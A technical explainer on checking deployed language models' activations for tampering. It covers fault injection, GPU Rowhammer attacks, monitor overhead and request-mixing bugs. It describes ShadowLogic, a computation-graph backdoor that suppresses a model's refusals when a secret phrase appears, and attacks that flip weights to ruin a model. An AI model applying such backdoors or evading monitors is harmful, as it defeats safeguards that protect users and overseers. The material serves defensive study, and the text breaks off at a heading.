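# Checking a deployed model's internal activations for tampering: methods, costs and limits

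## What is an activation integrity check?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. An activation integrity check tests whether a deployed model's activations are the ones it should have computed from its input. Faulty hardware, malicious software or the dishonest operator of a remote machine can alter them, often without triggering an error message, and the model still produces an answer from the altered numbers. The check can run in a wrapper, which is software around the model that reads or tests its activations without changing its layers or its weights (the numbers set during training).

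### From a prompt to the next token

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and rows of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each token's row becomes the first value of its residual stream, a vector that every later part of the network reads and adds to.

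The vectors then pass through this model's stack of 32 blocks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides each block into two steps. The attention step multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, converts the results into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values weighted by those proportions. Llama 3 does this in 32 parallel units called heads, and every four heads share one set of keys and values. Only the attention step moves information between tokens. The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

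Both steps add their result to the residual stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after block $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward step. Since the blocks only add, an error that enters the stream in block 5 is still there when block 6 reads it, unless something later happens to cancel it. After the last block the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. That gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, from which the serving software picks the next token.

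Every number the model computes between the token numbers and the probabilities is an activation, and most activations are short-lived. The 14,336 feed-forward numbers last only until the next multiplication has used them, and then the GPU reuses their memory. A residual-stream vector in a 16-bit format takes 8 KiB, so a wrapper that copied it after each of the 32 blocks would collect 256 KiB per token.

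Keys and values last longer. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how serving systems manage them, describe generation as two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt, in one pass or a few, and each attention layer writes the keys and values of the prompt tokens into a store, the KV cache. Decode then produces one token per pass. Each pass computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, reads all the earlier keys and values from the cache, and appends one new pair per layer. For one request the cache occupies

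$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b \ \text{bytes}$$

with $L$ layers, $H$ key/value heads, $D$ numbers per head, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. For the small Llama 3 ($L=32$, $H=8$, $D=128$, $b=2$) that comes to 128 KiB per token, or 1 GiB for a text of 8,192 tokens.

The longer an entry stays in the cache, the more output tampering with it can affect. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the cache ends up with about 1,500 entries in each layer, but the model reads entries about 625,000 times per layer over the whole answer. It reads each prompt token's key at every decode step, so one altered key can disturb every token that follows. Some systems also let requests that open with the same text share stored blocks, as Li and colleagues explain, so an altered key in a shared block can reach several users.

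### What counts as integrity

Integrity is relative to a specification. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking a remote provider's work, the specification includes the architecture, the weights, the number format, the settings for choosing tokens and the random seed. A run passes if it departs from the specification by no more than harmless numerical noise. The check doesn't assess whether the answer is true or harmful, so a harmful answer passes if the model computed it correctly. A run with a corrupted activation fails even if the answer reads well.

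Behaviour monitoring uses activations to assess the content a model reads or writes. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that captures activations from vLLM, a popular serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users at once). Its uses include detecting hallucinated answers and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. An integrity check may well read the same activations, but a behaviour monitor does not check whether the engine computed them correctly. If a fault has altered them, its result will be based on the altered numbers.

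A hash of the weight file is a short code computed from the file's contents. In practice any change to the file changes the code, so an operator can confirm before loading that the file is the right one. The hash can't replace an activation integrity check, because it doesn't cover anything that happens after loading. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chip running a language model keeps moving weights, activations and cached keys and values through memory, where they can change before use. A correct hash also doesn't show that the GPU multiplied correctly.

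### What a wrapper may do

An integrity wrapper can check a model's activations without changing the model's architecture. The least invasive way is to copy an array at a hook, a point in the running model where outside code receives an activation, and test the copy elsewhere. Ko and colleagues call this passive programming, and it does not affect generation. Their plug-in also has an active mode that changes activations to steer the output, which an integrity wrapper should not do. A wrapper can also insert an operation between two layers that returns its input unchanged while computing something from it, such as a sum.

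The most invasive option is to replace a layer with one that computes the same function and also checks itself. The new layer is mathematically equivalent, though the last digits of its output may differ. Engineers already replace operations in finished models for other reasons. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes replacing most of the relevant operations in a model running on vLLM with versions that add numbers in a fixed order, while keeping the model's weights.

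An activation integrity check does not retrain the model or add weights inside it. Probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, are a borderline case. They have trained weights, but they still qualify because those weights sit in the wrapper and the model never uses the probe's output. SILK, a hardware design, does not qualify because it hides its check bits in the lowest bits of the stored weights, which changes them slightly.

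Any wrapper around the model has to observe the running system and compare the observations with a criterion to reach a verdict. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, assigns the first job to the instrumentation and the second to the monitor. The monitor is harder to specify because the correct value of an activation is not a single number.

### Rounding and tolerance

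Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. It covers the range of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but with only two to three significant decimal digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between to one of them.

So the order of addition matters. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next value that can be stored, so adding 1.0 rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1.0 again. Both results come from normal rounding, and they differ only in the last stored bit.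 A hardware fault that flipped that bit would produce the same difference, so comparing the two values can't show whether a fault or a reordering caused it.

GPUs change the order of addition as the server's load varies. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, but it splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing together. The company sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 answers gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

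A tiny numerical difference can make two runs pick different tokens when the top two are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second had "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Once two runs have picked different tokens, their activations belong to different texts, so an integrity check that compares runs has to feed both the same tokens.

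A check therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that it accepts as harmless rounding. The size of the tolerance depends on how the operator runs the model. With the fixed-order operations, all 1,000 Qwen answers were identical, so the tolerance can be zero on one fixed setup, but a test batch on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. These operations guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the guarantee with ReproFuse, which produces identical bits on different GPU architectures by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation, a combined multiplication and addition. Operators who want neither the slowdown nor the restriction need a nonzero tolerance, and the check will miss alterations smaller than that tolerance.

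### Five things to compare an activation with

An activation integrity check can test an arithmetic identity, a relation that holds for any input if the computation was right. For example, multiplying the input (2, 3) by a weight matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) gives (17, 14), which sums to 31. The rows of the matrix sum to 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If the two totals differ by more than rounding allows, there was an error in the multiplication or in the sums. The row sums can be computed in advance, and the wrapper doesn't need a second copy of the model.

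An integrity check can compare data with an earlier copy of itself. A key in the cache should come back exactly as it went in. No arithmetic is done on it in between, so even a single flipped bit counts as a mismatch. Qi and colleagues attach a 32-bit check to each small unit of activations or cached data when the chip writes it to memory, and verify it when the chip reads it back. This method can't detect a value that was already wrong when it was first stored.

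One way to check activations is to run the specified model again on the same tokens, either on another machine or later on the same one, and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this as a comparison between a provider's run and a verifier's replay. The verifier can process the prompt and the finished answer together in one prefill instead of generating the answer token by token. Prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, according to a figure cited by Karvonen and colleagues. To save bandwidth, the provider can send a fingerprint, which is a short summary of the activations, instead of the full arrays. A replay covers the whole computation up to the point of comparison, but it needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between the two machines.

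*A fixed limit* flags any value outside a set range. If a layer never produces values above 50 on ordinary text, a value of a million is suspect. Bit flips can easily cause such jumps. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 in bfloat16 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit barely changes the value, so a fixed limit won't detect it. This check takes the least computation of the five comparisons but is also the coarsest.

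Instead of a single limit, the wrapper can use a *profile of normal runs*, which is a statistical description of typical activations, and flag activations that fit it badly. Of the five checks, only this one is much use against crafted inputs. When a prompt is designed to mislead a model, the model still computes its activations as specified, so an identity check or a replay will find no error, but the activations may be unusual. An ordinary question on a rare subject or in a rare language may also fit the profile badly, so a bad fit is weaker evidence of tampering than a computation error.

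### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A check's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of altered cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered cases it flags. Both are needed, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Widening a given test's tolerance can lower both rates but cannot raise either. Researchers often report the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

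Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold by collecting scores from trusted runs on every setup they regard as acceptable. They treat the spread of those scores as harmless noise and flag anything outside it. The spread widens as the acceptable hardware becomes more varied. One version of their method examines output tokens. For one Qwen model, it was much better at detecting a slight change in how randomly the provider chose tokens when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU than when runs from two types were pooled.

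A detection rate also applies only to the alterations tested in the experiment that measured it. If a provider secretly quantizes the weights to 4 bits, nearly every activation changes in every pass, so a check has thousands of chances to detect it. A single flipped bit can be harder to detect because it may change only one number in one pass.

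## What can alter a model's activations while it is running?

An activation depends on the input, the weights, the operations the software performs, and the hardware that does the arithmetic and stores the results. A fault or an attacker can interfere with any of these. Operators already have some safeguards. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair or report flipped bits. A file hash confirms that a model file is the right one, and a signature on a software package shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. These safeguards cover data in storage or in transit, but not the arithmetic.

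### Errors inside the processor

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces a wrong result without signaling an error. A high-energy particle or degrading silicon can flip a bit inside a processor while it is multiplying. The input, weights and code stay intact, and perhaps only one number in one pass is wrong. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can't catch the error, because the product is already wrong when it reaches memory and is stored with valid check bits.

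*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) measures how much hardware errors reduce a language model's accuracy. The paper's tool, LLMFI, uses hooks to flip one bit in each run. The tool imitates computation errors by changing an activation just after a layer produces it, and memory errors by changing a weight just before a layer uses it. The study doesn't estimate how often these errors occur on real GPUs.

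The models were Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. All ran in float16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, compared with eight in bfloat16. Seven of the thirteen tasks were English reasoning tests with fixed answer choices, two were multilingual tests of the same kind, two were mathematics and two were programming. For each question, the researchers injected a fault at a random place in a random block and did this ten times. The models always output the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the fault.

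LLMFI splits prefill into two steps. It first runs the whole prompt through the model only to fill the KV cache, then runs the last prompt token again to produce the first token of the answer. Decode covers every later token. The table gives percentage accuracy on four of the tasks, averaged over the three models. In each pair, the first figure is for a flipped activation and the second for a flipped weight.

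| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 / 82.05 | 79.47 / 83.12 | 83.71 / 83.71 |
| ARC (science questions) | 76.31 | 75.73 / 74.93 | 73.41 / 75.82 | 76.22 / 76.31 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.22 | 60.39 / 59.29 | 59.97 / 59.02 | 60.47 / 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 / 38.23 | 38.48 / 37.43 | 41.99 / 41.85 |

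The largest average losses in the study were about 4.2 points among the fixed-choice tests (on BoolQ) and 5.0 points among the tasks with longer answers (on HumanEval). Additional runs on Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3 models gave similar results. The two multilingual tests showed little effect, but the models scored so poorly on them even without faults that they had little accuracy to lose.

### Why early faults do most harm

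On BoolQ and ARC the first token is the answer, so a fault during decode comes too late to change it. Flipped activations did less damage in prefill than in the first-token pass, probably because a flipped activation in prefill usually belongs to one of many prompt tokens and can affect the answer only through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. The first-token pass handles a single token, and an error there has a short path to the answer. On these two tests, flipped weights did more damage in prefill, where a changed weight acts on every prompt token, than in the first-token pass, where it acts on only one.

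In mathematics and programming tasks, each token of the answer becomes input for the next, so a wrong first token can change the whole answer. The model also rereads a wrong cache entry at every later step. A flipped weight stays wrong until the answer ends, whereas a flipped activation is wrong in only one pass. Huang and colleagues say this is why weight faults caused larger losses on HumanEval.

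The small losses in decode partly reflect the design of the experiment. LLMFI injected each fault at a random step, with up to 512 tokens allowed on HumanEval, so some faults came after a short answer had already ended. When the researchers fixed the step instead, Phi recovered less often from faults at early steps than at late ones. On one mathematics problem, they also injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They guess that those two steps produced tokens the reasoning depended on, such as a number needed later in the calculation.

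### Which layers and which bits

A fault in the first-token pass lowered Phi's accuracy on ARC from 85.20% to between 81.26% and 82.21% if it hit any of the first 29 blocks, and to between 80.16% and 80.39% if it hit one of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that later blocks partly correct earlier errors, and that an error near the end has too few blocks after it to be corrected this way. The correction is modest, since faults in the first 29 blocks still lowered accuracy by three to four points.

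Differences within a block were larger. In the last block, on BoolQ, faults did the most harm in the down-projection, the layer that shrinks the expanded feed-forward vector back to the width of the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 84.00% to 76.78% for Phi, from 82.13% to 72.13% for DeepSeek and from 85.01% to 74.58% for Gemma. The layer that expands the vector was the most resilient.

According to the researchers, expansion spreads an error out and reduction concentrates it. In Phi, the expanding layer turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. An error in one of them enters the next multiplication as one term in a sum of thousands, so each result shifts only a little. The down-projection outputs just 3,072 numbers, and an error in one of them goes into the residual stream undiluted. But the down-projection is also the last layer in the last block, with almost nothing after it to correct a mistake,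 so this experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of position. Huang and colleagues nevertheless use width to decide which layers should get a checksum.

The position of the flipped bit mattered most. For prefill faults in Phi on BoolQ, flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit in float16, cut accuracy to 62.79%, while no other position took it below 80.46%. If flips at the other fifteen positions did not reduce accuracy, the average over all sixteen would be 82.7%. Huang and colleagues measured 82.71% for flips at random positions, so bit 14 could account for nearly all of the loss.

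The study ranks bfloat16, the usual format for language models, as the least able to recover, behind quantized integers, float16 and 32-bit numbers. The bit flip that turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16 turns it into only 32,768 in float16.

A model's architecture also affects how vulnerable it is to faults. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward networks, or experts. In the 41.9-billion-parameter version of Phi, only 20–30% of the experts were active on the ARC and BoolQ benchmarks, so many flipped weights had no effect. It was about as vulnerable to flipped activations as the ordinary version. The small router that picks the experts was highly sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, so a random fault rarely hits it.

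### Bit flips from another tenant

A program can also flip bits in another program's memory. GPU memory stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from the rows beside it until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. On a GPU that several customers share, one customer's program can change another's data this way without accessing it.

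Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card. They then used single flips to damage the weights of five image classifiers. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a float16 weight reduced average accuracy from 71.26% to about 0.1% in the worst of 50 attempts. Flips in the lower bits of a weight made almost no difference, which agrees with the LLMFI results.

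Their attack assumed that attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU and that ECC was off. ECC is off by default on cards of this type because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in the researchers' tests. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's scheme for partitioning a GPU among customers, and its confidential-computing mode, prevent this attack by keeping two customers' data out of the same memory bank.

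After an earlier attack flipped eight bits on one card, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end cards in *GDDRHammer*. They found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per memory bank. They also used an ordinary program to flip a bit in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies. This gave the program read and write access to all the memory of both the GPU and the host computer. The Hacker News (2026) reported a similar attack, GPUBreach, in April. An attacker with this access can change any activation, as well as a wrapper's stored reference values.

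NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC, which stopped the first of these attacks. In August 2026 Lin, Saileshwar and others at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack that defeats ECC on four workstation cards. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a protected chunk and detects two, but with three it can "correct" the data to a wrong value. A day of hammering one memory bank on an A6000 with ECC on caused one silent corruption and eleven errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, each of which stopped every program on the card. ECC therefore still turned most of the damage into visible crashes, and an activation check would have to catch only the silent corruption.

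According to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, NVIDIA now advises operators to keep ECC on but not to treat it as a complete defence. It also advises them to isolate the GPU from the host's memory and watch the ECC error counts. The danger seems greatest on shared workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers found no bit flips on HBM, the memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100. It adds that an attacker may still be able to take over an A100, a question NVIDIA has not settled.

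### Changed weights and changed graphs

An attacker who can choose which weights to change can ruin a model's performance by changing very few. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier attack, run in software, that searched for the most sensitive weights in an 8-bit version of the small Llama 3 model and reduced its score from 67.3% to zero with three bit flips. Random flips did much less damage in LLMFI's tests on Phi, where one flip in a weight during prefill lowered the average score over the thirteen tasks from 65.5% to 64.0%, and two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%.

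If bits flip in the GPU's memory after the model has loaded, hashing the model file does not detect the change, because the file on disk is still correct. The operations and the prompt are also still correct.

Changing a model's operations can alter its activations even if every weight stays the same. Many deployed models come as a computation graph, a file that lists the operations and their order along with the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the graphs of two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. These operations alter the activations to suppress the model's refusals, but only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The success rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for one model and 70% for the other, while answers to ordinary prompts looked normal and took about 1.2% longer.

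A checksum of the weights doesn't detect a change to the model's computational graph, because the weights stay the same. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the entire graph and comparing it with a public register of trusted versions. That should work if the registered version is clean. If an attacker alters the graph before the publisher hashes and signs it, the hash and signature will be valid for the altered version.

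### Serving software and remote machines

A serving engine gives its own code, and any plug-ins it loads, access to activations in memory. A plug-in with an active mode, such as the one for vLLM described earlier, can change them on purpose, and a bug can change them by accident. Both can happen without any change to the weights or the graph. ECC doesn't detect these changes, because it protects whatever value a program writes. A signature identifies a plug-in's publisher but doesn't show what the code will do with an activation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering with the runtime environment as a threat to deployed models, along with break-ins at the registries where operators download them. Hostile plug-ins also threaten the wrapper, which often runs in the same process.

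When a model is too large for one computer, an operator may run some of its blocks on a remote machine. For the small Llama 3, the local machine would send out 4,096 numbers per token and get 4,096 back. The remote machine could use coarser weights, skip a block or return made-up numbers while everything on the local machine stayed correct. The operator can hash only the local files. An encrypted connection protects the numbers in transit but doesn't show how the remote machine computed them. ECC and signed software on the remote machine help only if that machine's owner is honest, or if the hardware can prove what it is running.

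### Crafted inputs

An attacker can also cause unusual activations with a prompt, without modifying the system. Zhang and colleagues define adversarial inputs as ones that cause unsafe or incorrect outputs without any change to the model's architecture or parameters. The model still computes its activations as specified, so the attacker has not altered them in the strict sense. ECC, hashes and signatures will not detect the attack, and neither will any check that the computation is correct, however precise it is.

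The remaining option is the profile of normal runs. It could use the distance between a new input's embedding and those of past harmless requests, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Research on defences of any kind is thin, at least for models that run on phones and other small devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on such models. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did.

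### Which checks could notice each source

Whether a check can detect an alteration depends on where its reference comes from. In the earlier example, a weight matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) turned the input (2, 3) into outputs that add up to 31. If the 4 becomes a 6, the outputs add up to 35. Row sums computed before the change still give 31, so the check detects the error, but row sums computed after it give 35, so the check misses it. Likewise, a second run detects a changed weight or graph only if it uses clean copies, because rerunning the altered model reproduces the same wrong activations.

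The table shows what each kind of check could notice in principle, assuming that the wrapper and its reference values are intact.

| Source of alteration | Arithmetic identity | Comparison with an earlier copy | Second run | Fixed limit | Profile of normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor error | Yes, in the layers it covers | No, the value is wrong when first stored | Yes | Large errors only | Sometimes |
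| Bit flip in a stored activation, key or value | No, if the flip comes between two checked operations | Yes | Yes | Large errors only | Sometimes |
| Changed weight in memory | Yes, with row sums from before the change | Yes, if it covers the weights | Yes, with clean weights | Large errors only | Sometimes |
| Changed computation graph | No, each operation is computed correctly | No | Yes, with a clean graph and a prompt that triggers the change | Rarely | Sometimes |
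| Software in the serving process | Only if the change falls inside a checked operation | Only if the change comes between storing and reading | Yes, on a clean system | Large errors only | Sometimes |
| Remote machine running some layers | Yes, if the operator has trusted row sums and receives each layer's input and output | No | Yes | Large errors only | Sometimes |
| Crafted input | No | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes |

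## How does a wrapper read activations, and what does the reading cost?

Researchers usually read a running model's activations with a PyTorch forward hook, which takes only a few lines of Python but slows a serving engine badly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown in *Language Model Security Modules*, using vLLM to run Qwen3-4B, a small model, on an H100 GPU. A monitor that read one layer through a hook cut throughput to 35–49% of normal. Throughput stayed at or above 96.4% of normal when the same monitor ran inside the engine's own GPU code.

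### How a forward hook works

Developers write most of these models in PyTorch, a library that builds a network out of modules. A module can be a single matrix multiplication, an attention step or a whole block, and its `forward` function computes its output. A programmer can attach a Python function, called a hook, to any module without changing the model's code. Each time `forward` finishes, PyTorch calls the hook and passes it the module's input and output. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hook can reach only what enters or leaves a module, not values computed partway through it.

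The delay occurs because the hook makes the CPU wait for the GPU. The CPU runs the Python code and queues operations, called kernels, for the GPU without waiting for the results, so the GPU normally has more work lined up. When a hook fires, the GPU may not have computed the array yet, and the hook receives only a reference to a place in GPU memory. If the hook then copies the array to main memory in the ordinary way, the CPU has to stop until the GPU has worked through the queue and sent the data. Meanwhile, the CPU queues nothing new, so the GPU soon runs out of work. With one such hook on each of 32 blocks, this happens 32 times per decode step.

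### Why serving engines avoid Python

Even a hook that copies nothing can slow inference significantly, because it forces the engine to run Python during each pass. One decode step consists of many small kernels, and starting them one by one from the CPU can take longer than running them. Serving engines therefore use CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations. vLLM records one for each batch size at startup (*Breaking the Ice*, a 2026 study of vLLM's startup time), then replays them during service. A replay repeats the same kernels with the same array shapes and memory addresses, without the CPU (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026).

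A Python hook runs while vLLM records the graph, but the recording contains only the GPU operations, so the hook doesn't run on replay and the wrapper receives nothing. To keep the hook working, the operator has to turn the graphs off and run the model in eager mode, where Python starts every kernel.

In one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, Yu and colleagues measured the overhead of both waiting for copies and running Python. They compared several ways of reading the model's activations during a prefill of 64 sequences of 128 tokens each and during the decode steps that followed. The methods included their own tool, DMI-Lib, both in its normal form and without its GPU buffer, which made it fall back on Python callbacks.

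| Method | Runs Python callbacks | Model waits for copies | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch forward hooks | Yes | Yes | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in output | No | Yes | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | Yes | Mostly no | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| DMI-Lib | No | Mostly no | 1.36% | 5.05% |

During prefill, copying activations caused most of the slowdown because the model processed 8,192 tokens at once and produced a lot of data. Each decode step in this test covered only 64 tokens, so there was little to copy, but losing the CUDA graph slowed the many small kernels. A wrapper that monitors a whole conversation has to avoid both slowdowns.

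Research tools incur all of this overhead. Blum and colleagues used NNsight and TransformerLens, two popular libraries for studying activations, to modify one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The time per output token rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI, which puts such operations into the CUDA graph. Reading activations with the two libraries was also very slow.

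The slowdown depends on the model and the tool's version. *vLLM-Lens*, a hook-based plug-in from a UK government code repository, was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it read one layer of OPT-30B. A model that large gives the GPU more work per kernel, which probably hides much of the time spent starting kernels. In the same test, vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version 0.6.3, but a newer version of NNsight, then in development, roughly matched vLLM-Lens on a single GPU.

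### Matching activations to requests

A wrapper also has to know which request an activation belongs to. Research code usually handles a batch as a block with one row per text. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that serving engines instead join the tokens of many requests into one long array. Requests constantly enter and leave the batch, so the layout changes from pass to pass. vLLM-Lens reads the engine's record of where each request begins and copies only the slice for the request it needs.

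To test what happens when a monitor mixes up requests, Zhang and colleagues tied its stored data to positions in the batch instead of to requests. They also stopped clearing the data when a new request took over a position. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the monitor released 878 responses it had previously refused. An integrity check with the same bug would compare one user's activations with another user's expected values, so it would raise false alarms or pass a request it had never examined.

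Prefix caching prevents a wrapper from reading some activations. When a prompt opens with text that the engine has already processed, the engine reuses the stored keys and values and skips the computation that would produce the activations. Zhang and colleagues' system, LMSM, avoids this problem by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes. That is enough for a monitor that works from one summary of the prompt. A wrapper that has to check every prompt token must either turn prefix caching off or rely on the check it made when the engine first computed the cached entries.

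LMSM also detects missing readings. Each time the GPU copies an activation, it writes the current step number beside it, and the monitor compares that number with the expected one. When the researchers removed the capture for 384 requests and dropped a single reading from each of 32 more, LMSM treated all 416 as failures. An integrity wrapper needs a similar check, because otherwise a request with no readings looks the same as a request with no errors.

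### Why attention scores are missing

Attention scores, the proportions that weight the values in the attention step, take up a lot of memory. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the full matrix of scores has about 67 million entries per head. Storing the scores as 16-bit numbers for all 32 heads in one layer of the small Llama 3 would take 4.3 GB.

Serving engines avoid this with FlashAttention, a fused kernel, meaning one GPU program that performs several operations without writing the intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. It loads the keys in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. For each block it computes the raw scores, uses them to weight the values, adds the result to a running output and discards the scores. The final proportion for key $c$ is

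$$p_c = e^{S_c - L}, \qquad L = m + \log \ell$$

where $S_c$ is the raw score, $m$ is the largest raw score for that token and $\ell$ is the sum of the terms $e^{S_j - m}$ over all keys $j$. The kernel knows $L$ only after the last block, and by then it has discarded most of the raw scores. No hook can copy the finished scores, because they never exist as an array in memory.

A wrapper can recompute attention scores. The vLLM Hook plug-in saves the queries and keys of chosen heads and calculates the scores from them afterwards. This suits behaviour monitoring but is weaker as an integrity check, because the recomputed scores are the ones the kernel should have used. A fault inside the kernel can therefore show up only in the attention step's output.

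Blum and colleagues instead built FlashInspect, a version of the kernel that exports every score above a threshold $\tau$. A token's scores sum to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, that is at most 100 per token, however long the text. The kernel selects scores before the final sum is available, but a key's provisional share can only shrink as more keys are processed, so a key that starts below the threshold never rises above it. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token inputs, FlashInspect reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores. The exported list leaves out the small scores, so a wrapper can't use it to test whether a full row sums to one.

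### vLLM's own extraction feature

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to save residual-stream vectors, which it calls hidden states, without a plug-in. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* explains that the feature builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together. Some draft models take the large model's residual stream as input, so vLLM already had code for passing it on. The new feature sends the vectors to a dummy draft model that does no drafting. The dummy stores them in its own KV cache, and a separate component, called a connector, writes them to disk.

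vLLM's hidden state extraction feature reuses vLLM's memory management and adds no overhead when it is off. The first version saved hidden states only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait for each write. The current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes background threads for writing and an option to save hidden states for output tokens too. Operators have to disable chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into smaller pieces. The feature exports only the residual stream, which is enough to compare two runs block by block. Checking one multiplication inside a block also requires that multiplication's own input and output.

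ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares vLLM's feature with DMI-Lib, the group's own competing tool, using Qwen3-4B on one A100. vLLM's feature reduced prefill throughput by 20.4% for a single request and by 41.7% for a batch of 32, even without counting storage. DMI-Lib reduced it by 14.0% and 2.7%, although it captured about 13 times as much data per token. Prefill produces activations faster than decode does, so a service that mostly generates long answers would probably lose less throughput.

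### DMI-Lib

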